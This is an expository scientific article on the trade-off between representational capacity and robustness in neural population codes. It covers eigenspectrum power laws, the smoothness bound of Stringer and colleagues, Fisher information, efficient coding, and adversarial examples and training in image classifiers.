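# The trade-off between representational capacity and robustness in brains and neural networks

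## What capacity and robustness mean for a neural code

A large group of neurons, in a brain or an artificial network, represents an image, a sound or a word by a pattern of activity across all its members, called a population code. The more independent ways the pattern can vary, the more inputs the group can tell apart, but the more ways small disturbances have to corrupt it. This creates a trade-off between representational capacity and robustness. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), a study of mice, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues write that high-dimensional, uncorrelated responses make the most efficient code, and lower-dimensional, correlated ones the most robust.

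Neuroscientists have argued about the efficiency of neural codes since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers took up robustness in the 2010s, after they found that image classifiers with excellent test scores fail on pictures altered too slightly for any viewer to notice. The two fields share a vocabulary but sometimes use it differently, and some of their disagreements are only about terminology.

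### The shape of a population's activity

If three neurons fire 5, 0 and 12 times in the second after an image appears, those three numbers define a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. Another image gives another point. With 1,000 neurons the space has 1,000 axes, but distances and angles are calculated the same way. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, call this the neural state space and use it for both brains and artificial networks.

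Several thousand images produce a cloud of points, and the trade-off is about the shape of that cloud. The basic measurement is covariance. The covariance of two neurons is the average, over all images, of the product of their deviations from their mean activities, so it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is a table of the covariances of every pair of neurons, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal.

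Principal component analysis rotates the axes to fit the cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (λ₁, λ₂, ...) and form the eigenspectrum. For example, two neurons with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.8 have the eigenspectrum 1.8 and 0.2. The total variance is still 2, but 90% of it lies along the first component.

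In many recordings the eigenspectrum comes close to a power law, in which the nth variance is proportional to n^(−α). The power-law exponent α says how steeply the variances fall: at α = 0 they are all equal, and a larger α means that fewer directions matter. To turn a spectrum into a count of effective dimensions, researchers often use the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If n of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of the matrix's rank, because shrinking one of those n variances slightly lowers the ratio to between n − 1 and n but leaves the rank unchanged. The ratio for the two correlated neurons is about 1.2.

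Here is what the exponent does to a population with 1,000 dimensions.

| Exponent α | Participation ratio | Variance in the first ten components | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 900 |
| 1 | about 34 | 39% | about 470 |
| 2 | about 2.5 | 94% | 6 |

The mouse recordings gave an exponent close to 1, as in the middle row. Such a code has 34 dimensions by the participation ratio, but its first 34 components leave out almost half the variance. The ratio squares each variance before adding, so the few largest dominate it and the long tail of small ones contributes little. Much of the dispute is about whether that tail carries useful detail or is a liability.

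A population can have many effective dimensions while representing only a few independent facts about the world. This is because the eigenspectrum and everything computed from it describe the space that the activity spans, which can have more dimensions than the surface on which the activity lies. A sheet of paper folded into a crane, for example, is still a two-dimensional surface, though the crane takes up three dimensions. The neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) makes this point in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* with a case from rats. The activity of hundreds of grid cells, which track an animal's position, lay mostly in about six dimensions according to principal component analysis, but within those six it kept to the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

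### Two hypotheses about the brain

The argument for neural codes with many dimensions began with efficiency. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between sense organ and cortex recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, where capacity is the greatest rate at which the channel could carry information. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, illustrates redundancy with an imaginary creature whose four DNA bases occur with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that uses the same number of binary digits for every base needs 2 digits per base. Giving the more common bases shorter code words reduces the average to 1.75, and the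 full sequence can still be recovered.

A visual scene is similarly redundant, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness and one receptor's signal largely predicts the next one's. The efficient coding hypothesis favours removing these correlations. Taken to the limit, this becomes whitening, a transformation that makes all variances equal and leaves a flat eigenspectrum (α = 0).

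A code carries more information when it spreads the same total variance over more components. Suppose the responses follow a bell curve along every component, and noise of variance 1 enters each component after the recoding. A component with variance λ then carries ½ log₂(1 + λ) bits. Ten units of variance carry about 1.7 bits in a single component, but 5 bits when spread evenly over ten.

Fine detail in natural scenes is faint, so a system that whitens its input has to amplify that detail, and it amplifies the receptors' noise too. Barlow explicitly assumed, as the first of his simplifications, that sensory pathways have no noise. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, included noise. Their theory reduces to Barlow's when there is no noise but leads to very different strategies when there is some, and its solution agreed with measured responses of the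 retina at every ratio of signal to noise. In Atick and Redlich (1992), *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, the retina whitens its input only as far as the need to suppress noise permits. Atick also observed that redundancy is what distinguishes signal from noise. So even the efficient-coding school did not recommend a flat spectrum unconditionally.

The rival hypothesis is that redundancy makes a neural code more robust. If a hundred neurons all carry the same signal and each adds independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise tenfold, but the hundred neurons then report only one number. On this view, the cortex discards dimensions to gain stability. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes, and later questions, the view that the dimensionality of image representations falls from one stage of vision to the next until activity occupies a small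 subspace that drives behaviour.

For some years, recordings seemed to favour low-dimensional codes. Perich recounts that, from the early 2000s, a handful of components explained most of the recorded activity in circuits from the locust's olfactory system to the primate's prefrontal cortex. He also notes that this may reflect the experiments, since an animal performing one simple laboratory task has little need to use many dimensions. Larger recordings under richer conditions have found more dimensions.

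Barlow changed his mind about compression. Humans have just over two million fibres in their two optic nerves and about a billion neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. Since processing cannot create information, Barlow (2001) concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that redundancy must increase on the way into the cortex. He added that a tightly packed code would make learning harder. To learn how often something happens, a brain needs to count its occurrences, but when most neurons are active for most inputs, it has nowhere to keep an accurate count.

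This does not support the low-dimensional hypothesis. Barlow explicitly set aside the correction of errors that arise inside the brain. Redundancy is also relative to the number of neurons, so the activity of a billion cells can be highly redundant and still spread over a great many dimensions.

### Sensitivity, and who chooses the disturbance

Dimensionality describes the whole cloud of responses, while robustness depends on how much the response to a single input changes when that input changes slightly. A network turns an input x, such as the 784 brightness values of a small image, into a response f(x). The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of every component of the response with respect to every input value. A small change δ in the input changes the response by about Jδ, and the size of this change depends on the direction of δ. The largest singular value of J is the greatest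 local sensitivity, which is the change in response per unit change of input in the most sensitive direction.

All this assumes a smooth code, in which a small change in input always produces a proportionately small change in response. If the code is not smooth, the derivatives do not exist. The Jacobian also varies from one input to the next, so low sensitivity at the tested images does not guarantee low sensitivity at others.

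An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause the largest error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a very simple classifier to show why such changes are easy to find. The classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s by checking whether a weighted sum of the pixels is above a threshold. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the sum, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the sum rises by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. The classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong, and 99% wrong when ε was a quarter of the range from black to white.

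If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker, the altered image is exactly as far from the original as before, but most of the effects on the sum cancel. If all the weights have the same size m, the sum typically changes by only ε·m·√n. For 784 pixels, the chosen change moves the sum 28 times as far as the random one.

The same square root appears beyond this toy model. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply, noise in a random direction must be about √d times larger than the worst-case change to flip a label, where d is the number of input dimensions. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise even when a small, well-chosen change would cause a mistake. They also showed that the factor is √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only within a random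 subspace of m dimensions. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions thus needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible.

This is also why training on random noise does not prepare a network for an adversarial attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a larger digit classifier that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarially perturbed inputs, reduced the error to 17.9%.

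In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave that method its standard form as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that maximizes the network's loss, its measure of error. They solve it approximately by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that increases the loss and pulling the result back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The outer problem is ordinary training, with the attacked images in place of the originals.

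The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation found within a stated size. Because the score depends on which perturbations are found, a better attack can only lower it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in a catalogue analysed by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, scores 75.28% when each pixel may change by 8/255 of its range, and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. Robust models have weaknesses besides their training, so it is fairer to compare them with ordinary versions of exactly the same architecture. In that comparison, their accuracy was on average between 4 and 14 percentage points lower across three image datasets. Bunzel measured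 accuracy, and a drop in accuracy does not show whether the network lost dimensions, features or anything else.

Disturbances can also arise inside the network. If every neuron adds noise of a fixed size to its response, a code that reacts strongly to a change of input makes that change easier to detect. A large Jacobian therefore helps against internal noise but hurts against someone who controls the input. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) used Fisher information, a measure of how precisely noisy responses determine a stimulus. They proved that population coding does not degrade even when responses are rough and highly sensitive, a regime many neuroscientists had thought the brain must avoid. A tiny, well-chosen change of input can still overwhelm a rough code.

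### Three meanings of capacity

"Capacity" is at least as ambiguous as "noise". In the neuroscience of population codes, it usually means the effective number of dimensions, which reflects how evenly activity spreads across dimensions and is measured with the eigenspectrum or the participation ratio.

Other researchers measure capacity by counting the things a representation can hold. Chung and Abbott describe manifold capacity, the largest number of object classes that a linear readout can tell apart. The responses to dogs of every breed, seen from every angle, form one region of the state space, and the responses to cats form another. A readout can separate more regions when each is small and has few dimensions, so by this measure capacity can rise as the dimensionality of each region falls. A related measure counts features, which are properties of the input that the network represents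 as directions in its activity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible because the directions need not be at right angles.

In machine-learning theory, capacity often just means the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues use it that way when they report that withstanding strong attacks takes significantly more capacity than classifying ordinary images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related theorem about the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a broad class of data, fitting n noisy examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is again the number of input dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on more general data a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Capacity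 in this sense is a resource for achieving robustness, and neither paper suggests that a network has to become smaller to be robust.

So the claim that capacity trades off against robustness may be right for dimensions, unsettled for features and backwards for parameters. People switch between these senses of capacity, sometimes within one argument. The Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* reports a proposal by Kenneth Harris, one of the leaders of the mouse study, that the brain's power law protects it from adversarial errors and that artificial networks make such errors because they lack it. His proposal concerns effective dimensions and worst-case changes, so parameter counts or tests with random noise cannot confirm or refute it on their own. Which kind of capacity, if any, does a network have to give up to become robust, and robust against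 what?

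## The theorem that ties smoothness to the eigenspectrum

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues proved the one exact result that connects effective dimensions with sensitivity. They showed that a smooth code cannot spread its variance too evenly. If the inputs vary along d dimensions, the responses contain no noise and the population is infinitely large, then the eigenspectrum of a differentiable code must fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)), where n is the rank of the eigenvalue.

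Here d is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, which can be far fewer than the number of pixels. Pictures of one striped pattern at every possible angle have d = 1, even if each picture has a million pixels, so the exponent must exceed 3. It must exceed 2 for d = 2, 1.2 for d = 10, and 1.02 for d = 100. Natural images vary in so many ways that their bound is barely above 1, close to the exponent measured in mice.

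The team measured the exponent before finding a theorem to explain it. In Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain’s Perceptions Balanced* (2019), Kenneth Harris recalls that they had no idea what the exponent meant. The explanation came from older mathematics on differentiable functions.

### One circular stimulus

The simplest case is a single angle θ, such as the tilt of a line. Tatsukawa and Teramae work with a code in which neurons come in pairs, and the nth pair responds with

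n^(−α/2)·cos nθ and n^(−α/2)·sin nθ

As θ goes once round the circle, the nth pair goes through n full cycles, so later pairs represent finer detail. If all angles are equally common, sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so these responses are already the principal components. Each response in the nth pair has variance n^(−α)/2. The variances come in equal pairs, but this does not affect the exponent, which is α.

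The derivatives of the two responses are −n^(1−α/2)·sin nθ and n^(1−α/2)·cos nθ. Their squares add up to n^(2−α), because sin² + cos² = 1. The squared sensitivity of the whole population is therefore

Σ n^(2−α) = 1 + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

The nth pair oscillates n times as fast as the first, which multiplies its squared derivative by n², but it is also weaker, which multiplies the squared derivative by n^(−α). Together these factors make the nth term proportional to n^(2−α). An infinite sum of terms n^(−p) is finite only if p exceeds 1, so α − 2 must exceed 1. This means α must exceed 3, which is 1 + 2/d for d = 1.

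The sum behaves very differently on the two sides of that bound:

| Exponent α | Sum for 1,000 frequencies | Sum for 2,000 frequencies | Behaviour as the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,500 | 2,001,000 | about quadruples with each doubling |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | doubles with each doubling |
| 3 | 7.49 | 8.18 | gains about 0.69 with each doubling |
| 4 | 1.6439 | 1.6444 | levels off at 1.6449 |

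Every response in this code has the same length, so as the stimulus goes once around its circle, the responses trace a closed curve on a sphere. With α = 4 and 1,000 frequencies, the sphere has a radius of 1.04 and the curve is 8.1 units long, slightly longer than the sphere's circumference of 6.5. With α = 2, the radius is only 1.28, but the curve is 199 units long, about 25 times the circumference. Doubling the number of frequencies to 2,000 lengthens this curve to 281 units.

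With infinitely many frequencies, the curve for α = 2 is continuous but infinitely long. Two angles that differ by a small amount δ produce responses about √(πδ) apart, so making δ a hundred times smaller makes this distance only ten times smaller. The ratio of the change in response to the change in angle therefore grows without limit as δ shrinks, which means the code has no derivative.

### Why the bound falls as the inputs get richer

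With d angles instead of one, each component has d whole-number frequencies, and the possible combinations form a grid of points in d-dimensional space. In *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding*, the preprint of their later paper, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2024) number the components from lowest to highest overall frequency. The number of grid points within a distance r of the origin grows roughly as r^d, like the volume of a ball, so the nth component has a frequency of order n^(1/d). For the thousandth component, n^(1/d) is 1,000 when d = 1, about 32 when d = 2, and only about 2 when d = 10. With more dimensions, more of the components are slow, so a code can use many components before it needs fast ones.

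Replacing n² with n^(2/d) turns the squared sensitivity into Σ n^(2/d − α), apart from a constant that depends only on d. The sum is finite only if α exceeds 1 + 2/d.

The bound can be proved without using sines and cosines. Suppose we divide the space of inputs into n cells, each about n^(−1/d) wide, and replace every response with the average response of its cell. If the code is smooth, the error is at most proportional to the cell width, so the mean squared error is at most proportional to n^(−2/d). The n averages span at most n dimensions, and the first n principal components leave out the least variance of any n dimensions. The variance beyond the nth component must therefore shrink at least as fast as n^(−2/d). In a power law, that variance is proportional to n^(1−α), so α must be at least 1 + 2/d. Ruling out α = 1 + 2/d takes a finer argument. With d = 10, halving the cell width takes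 1,024 times as many cells, which is why smoothness constrains the spectrum so weakly when inputs are high-dimensional.

Mathematicians knew bounds of this kind long before anyone applied them to neurons. They studied kernels, which are functions of two inputs. A population code's kernel gives the similarity of the responses to the two inputs, and its eigenvalues are the variances in the eigenspectrum. Jordão and Menegatto (2013), in *Jackson kernels*, recount Weyl's classical result that, for one-dimensional inputs, the eigenvalues of a kernel with k continuous derivatives fall faster than n^(−k−1/2). Reade later improved this to n^(−k−1) for positive kernels, the type that population codes produce. One derivative in the code corresponds roughly to two in the kernel, one for each input, so k = 2 and Reade's bound again gives the exponent 3. Mathematicians also found kernels whose eigenvalues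 fall at exactly these rates, so the bounds cannot be tightened.

For very rich inputs, smoothness requires almost nothing beyond finite variance. An infinite population whose spectrum follows a power law needs an exponent above 1 to keep its total variance finite, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. With d = 200, smoothness raises the minimum from 1 to 1.01. An exponent near 1 for natural images is therefore about as close to the limit for finite variance as it is to the limit for smoothness. Stringer and colleagues also ran a much better test using simple stimuli, for which the two limits are far apart.

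### A circle, a spiky ball and a fractal curve

Three shapes illustrate the theorem. Each is the path that a population's responses trace as a stimulus angle θ makes one full rotation. If the responses have only two components, cos θ and sin θ, the path is a circle. The circle has two dimensions regardless of the number of neurons, and a small change in θ moves the response by an equally small amount.

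Now suppose each of 1,000 neurons responds only to its own narrow range of angles. The variances are then nearly equal, so the spectrum is nearly flat, as efficient coding predicts when there is no noise. As the angle changes, the activity rises along one neuron's axis, falls back, and rises along the next. Projected into three dimensions, its path looks like a ball covered in spikes. A turn of about a third of a degree can move the response from one spike to another.

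The fractal curve, which is the infinite code with α = 2, lies between these extremes. Magnifying it always reveals new wiggles. Stringer compared it in Quanta Magazine to the coastline of England, where even a short walk passes many jagged edges. She considered this a problem for the brain because shifting an image slightly, or altering one pixel, could change its whole representation.

Harris's interpretation in the same article was that, with a slower decay, the representation of fine details would swamp that of the larger features. This is true of sensitivity but not of variance. In the code with α = 2 and 1,000 frequencies, the first pair of neurons accounts for 61% of the variance but only 0.1% of the squared sensitivity. The large features still dominate the activity, but small changes in the input show up almost entirely in the fine detail.

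### Why a steep spectrum does not prove smoothness

Although the theorem shows that a smooth code must have a steep spectrum, a steep spectrum doesn't guarantee that a code is smooth, or even moderately insensitive to small changes in the stimulus. For example, a population that responds with cos 1000θ and sin 1000θ has only two nonzero variances and a participation ratio of 2, and it traces the same circle as cos θ and sin θ. But the response goes round that circle a thousand times while the stimulus goes round once, so its squared derivative is one million. Turning a line by 0.18 degrees moves the response to the opposite side of the circle.

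That code is extremely sensitive but still differentiable. A small change to the earlier model produces one that is not. Let the nth pair respond with n^(−2)·cos n²θ and n^(−2)·sin n²θ. The variances fall as n^(−4), faster than the bound requires, but every pair adds exactly 1 to the squared sensitivity, which therefore grows without limit as pairs are added. This can happen because the eigenspectrum measures how much each component varies, but not how quickly it varies as the input changes.

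Tatsukawa and Teramae can treat every code with an exponent above the bound as smooth because in their model the frequency rises with the rank of the component. They take this ordering from recordings, where it holds approximately. Without that assumption, an exponent above the bound does not imply a smooth code. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024), for example, makes this inference without the assumption when it describes the exponents found in mouse and macaque visual cortex as constraining the brain to a continuous and differentiable code. The theorem shows only that the code of an infinite population cannot be differentiable if its spectrum falls too slowly.

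Even that inference is hard to make from a recording, because it depends on the far end of the spectrum, where there are no data. In *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*, Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026) give an example of a rough code whose spectrum looks much like the brain's. They modelled large networks of randomly connected neurons that are either on or off. The activity is chaotic, so the similarity of the responses to two inputs drops by a fixed amount as soon as the inputs differ at all. It then declines smoothly as the inputs move further apart.

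In a simplified version of the model, each response is the sum of a copy of the input, noise, and a rough part that is unrelated between images but identical each time the same image is shown. The rough part adds the same amount to every variance in the spectrum, which flattens its tail. With suitable settings, Bauer and colleagues obtained an exponent of about 0.97, close to the value in mice.

This is consistent with the theorem, since 0.97 is below the bound and the code is not differentiable. But it undermines the step from "about 1" to "smooth", because the values on either side of the bound are so close together. Bauer and colleagues also found that kernels gave the same exponent when they differed only at degrees of similarity that no two images in the set had. A collection of photographs contains few nearly identical pairs, so the responses to them hardly test the effect of small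 changes to an image. The model leaves out much of the real experiment, including the way the imaging method averages activity, so it does not show that the mouse's code is rough.

### What the bound means for a finite network

Brains and artificial networks have finitely many neurons, and if each neuron responds differentiably, so does the whole network, whatever its spectrum. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, drew the shapes of three codes whose neurons responded to narrow, medium or wide ranges of a stimulus. The shapes looked very different, but all three codes were infinitely differentiable.

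This complicates Harris's proposed link to adversarial examples. According to Quanta Magazine, he and his colleagues suspected that the representations in artificial networks are not totally continuous. But any finite network of ordinary units is continuous, so the idea makes more sense as a claim about what happens as networks get wider. If the exponent stays the same and later components keep encoding finer detail, sensitivity levels off when the exponent is above the bound and keeps growing when it is not.

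In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol, Harris and colleagues (2020) accept that real networks are finite but argue that sufficiently wide ones still show effects of the infinite limit. The width needed depends on the exponent α and on d. For d = 100, the bound is 1.02. The table gives the sum Σ n^(2/d − α), which is proportional to the squared sensitivity, for three exponents.

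| Exponent α | Sum for 1,000 components | Sum for 1,000,000 components | In the infinite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | about 2,500 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 16.5 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 13.1 |

A finite population's code changes gradually as its exponent crosses the bound. An exponent of 1.0 is on the rough side and 1.1 is on the smooth side, but with a thousand components the two codes differ by about a third. The theorem does provide a useful warning about width when the spectrum is far too flat, such as at α = 0.5.

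The exponent also doesn't depend on the scale of the responses. Multiplying every response by ten makes the squared sensitivity a hundred times larger but leaves α unchanged. Whether that matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the responses, since a readout that divides them by ten undoes the change.

### Average sensitivity, worst directions and readouts

The theorem limits the squared sensitivity summed over all directions in which the input varies and averaged over inputs, which is the average sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. When the input is a single angle, there is only one direction, so the total and the worst case coincide. With a 784-pixel image, networks with the same total can have very different worst cases. One network might have 784 singular values of 1, and another a single singular value of 28 with the rest equal to zero. The sum of squares is 784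 in both, but a small change in the second network's most sensitive direction moves its response 28 times as far as the same change moves the first network's.

An attacker can also change the input in ways that never occur in the data. Nassar and colleagues state the theorem for inputs that lie on a d-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. Suppose each input consists of an angle θ and a second quantity z, which is zero in every image shown. If one neuron adds 1000z to its response, the eigenspectrum stays the same because z never varies, but an attacker who changes z slightly can still change the response greatly. Adversarial perturbations need not resemble natural variation, so a spectrum computed from natural images may miss the directions that attackers use.

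The theorem also doesn't cover how later neurons or layers read the code. In the circular code with α = 2 and 1,000 frequencies, the first ten pairs hold 94% of the variance but only 1% of the squared sensitivity. A readout that uses only those pairs keeps most of the signal and avoids most of the roughness, so a decoder can recover the stimulus accurately even from a code that is not differentiable.

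The same holds for learning from examples. Stringer and colleagues had suggested that a differentiable code may help an animal generalize to new stimuli. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that when examples are few, success depends mainly on whether the largest components suit the task, and the tail matters little. They trained readouts from their smooth codes to produce a response with a single peak at one angle. The medium-width code did best with ten examples, but the narrow code did best with a great many. They also give cases in which a non-differentiable code generalizes better than a differentiable one. In the rough network of Bauer and colleagues, a linear readout learned to tell photographs of cars from those of planes with 80% accuracy after about 4,000 examples (chance is 50%).

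These readouts were tested on new inputs of the usual kind, not adversarial ones, so their success shows that a rough code can be useful but not that it is safe. A smooth code doesn't guarantee safety either. Nassar and colleagues point out that the theorem relates a network's input directly to its final representation and does not cover the layers in between. If an early layer is smooth but a later one multiplies small differences a thousandfold, a tiny change in the input can still change the network's answer.

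## Theories that place the cost in noise, energy or network size

Tatsukawa and Teramae proved that rough codes lose no information to random noise, so something else must explain why the brain avoids a flat spectrum. They propose that the explanation is energy. An older line of theory attributes the slope of the spectrum to noise in the input. In machine learning, theorists have studied whether robustness requires more parameters or reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

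### Fisher information in a rough code

Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of a population's responses change as the stimulus changes. Its reciprocal is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of the stimulus can have. If the stimulus is an angle and the Fisher information is 10,000, the typical error is at least 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees.

The model of Tatsukawa and Teramae uses the circular code described above, in which the responses of the nth pair of neurons go through n cycles for each full turn of the stimulus. The model has two sources of noise. Input noise, with standard deviation σ₁, shifts the angle before any neuron responds. Neural noise, with standard deviation σ₀, then affects each neuron's response independently.

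Let H be the squared sensitivity of the population, which is Σ n^(2−α) in this code. Turning the stimulus by a small angle δ moves the response by δ√H in one particular direction, and only noise in that direction can hide the movement. Neural noise has a variance of σ₀² there. Input noise adds σ₁²H, because the population reacts to an accidental shift of the angle exactly as it does to a real one. The Fisher information is the squared signal per unit of angle divided by the variance of this noise:

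I = H / (σ₀² + σ₁²H)

The table gives the result for 1,000 pairs of neurons with σ₀ = σ₁ = 0.01. The last column is the population's total mean squared activity, Σ n^(−α).

| Exponent α | H | Fisher information | Smallest typical error | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,500 | just under 10,000 | 0.57° | 7.49 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 0.57° | 1.64 |
| 3 | 7.49 | 8,820 | 0.61° | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 6,220 | 0.73° | 1.08 |

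The information cannot exceed 1/σ₁², which is 10,000 here. Input noise that turns the line affects the neurons in the same way as a real turn, so no code can remove it. A more sensitive code amplifies the signal and the input noise equally, while the neural noise stays the same size and matters less. In an infinite population, H is infinite for every exponent up to 3, and the information equals its upper limit. The information falls below this limit only when the exponent exceeds 3 and the code becomes smooth.

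The formula approximates each response as a straight line over the range of the input noise. This approximation fails for the fastest neurons, because with σ₁ = 0.01 a typical shift moves the thousandth pair through more than one and a half cycles. The conclusion for α = 2 still holds because the 30 slowest pairs, for which the approximation is reasonable, already provide about 9,680 units of information. Adding neurons cannot reduce the information, and the ceiling applies to any code.

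Simulations confirmed that the slow pairs matter most. Tatsukawa and Teramae built a decoder that chooses the most probable angle given the responses, and removed neurons from it. Removing the fastest neurons first barely changed the estimate until only the slowest were left, but removing the slowest first damaged it early. A pair that goes through 500 cycles gives the same response at 500 different angles, so it can refine an estimate but cannot produce one alone.

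### The price of activity

Tatsukawa and Teramae argue that the brain does not use an even flatter spectrum because flatter spectra need more activity. They score each code by its Fisher information minus γ times its mean squared activity, so a larger γ penalizes activity more. In an infinite population, all exponents up to the 1 + 2/d bound give the same information, so the best of them is the steepest, which uses the least activity. Beyond the bound, a steeper spectrum reduces activity further but loses information. The optimum therefore lies exactly at the bound, provided that γ is not too large. The same reasoning works for any penalty that falls as the exponent rises.

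This sharp optimum exists only in the infinite limit. In the population of 1,000 pairs, information declines gradually as α increases, and the best exponent depends on γ, the penalty on activity relative to information. It is about 2 when γ is 64 and about 2.5 when γ is 2,060. For smaller populations, the theory cannot predict an exponent unless someone first measures this penalty.

The result also depends on what is assumed to use energy. *Efficient coding under constraint drives neural systems towards criticality and sloppiness* (2026) likewise maximizes Fisher information under an energy limit, but applies the limit to precision, the reciprocal of the noise variance. The best solution then puts nearly all the precision into the one direction that carries the stimulus, and the model needs an extra penalty to keep the other directions from collapsing. *Temporal smoothness constraints on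 efficient neurobiological codes imply temporal specialization* (2026) adds a penalty for activity that changes over time, which most such models leave out. Tatsukawa and Teramae did not try to model metabolism realistically.

The ceiling on information is disputed. In the model that predicts it, input noise makes all the neurons fluctuate together exactly as a change of stimulus would, a pattern called differential correlations. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) looked for a ceiling in recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons from each of five mice viewing striped patterns tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. They measured how the noise in each direction grows with the number of neurons and how closely it lines up with the signal. In one mouse, the information available to a linear decoder grew roughly as the square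 root of the number of neurons, with no sign of levelling off, and the other four gave similar results.

That conclusion extrapolates far beyond the recorded neurons, and Moosavi and colleagues accept that the information in the retina sets a final limit. But if input noise is negligible over the relevant range, the formula reduces to I = H/σ₀². Information is then proportional to squared sensitivity, and a rough code is much better than a smooth one.

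These results don't establish whether a rough code is safe from an adversary. Fisher information describes how well the best possible decoder can perform under small random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the disturbance and faces whatever decoder training has produced. The model also leaves out input changes that shouldn't affect the answer, which are what make adversarial examples troubling. Its only input is the angle that the decoder has to report, so any change to the input changes the correct answer. Its higher-dimensional version still requires the decoder to estimate every input separately. An image classifier has to ignore most of its input, and attacks work by changing things it should have ignored.

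### Noise in the input and the slope of the spectrum

Efficient coding theory predicts a sloped spectrum without assuming smoothness. Atick and Redlich derived how the retina's filters should change with the light level. In dim light, the random arrival of the few available photons is a large source of noise, so the retina should suppress fine detail that it would amplify in bright light. From this, they calculated how contrast sensitivity should change with brightness and compared the resulting curves with measurements of human vision.

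*A theory of maximizing sensory information* (van Hateren, 1992) derives the slope explicitly. In the model, a noisy stimulus passes through a filter into a neuron that has a limited range of responses and adds its own noise. The filter multiplies each component of the stimulus by a gain, and the derivation finds the gains that transmit the most information without exceeding the neuron's range.

The same total variance carries more bits when it is spread over more components, so a filter does better by turning down the strong components and using the range for weaker ones. When input noise is negligible, the best power gain for a component of variance S is proportional to 1/S. All components then leave the filter with the same variance, so the output spectrum is flat.

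When input noise dominates, amplifying a weak component mostly amplifies noise. Over a certain range of components, the best gain is proportional to the square root of the component's variance S, which makes the output variance proportional to S^1.5. A component with a hundredth of the strongest component's variance in the stimulus has a thousandth of its variance in the output, so the filter makes the spectrum steeper.

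The power of natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, and the number of components up to a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency, so the variance of the nth component falls roughly as 1/n. The best output exponent is then 0 when noise is negligible and 1.5 when it dominates. Stringer and colleagues measured an exponent near 1, which lies between these limits. However, a single noise level would not produce a clean power law. The strong components would be well above the noise and the weak ones would not, so the spectrum would be flat at first and steeper in the tail.

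Recordings from the retina fit partial whitening. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from 152 output cells of salamander retinas during natural movies. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. The theory concerns the first stages of vision, though, and the cortex might reshape the spectrum afterwards.

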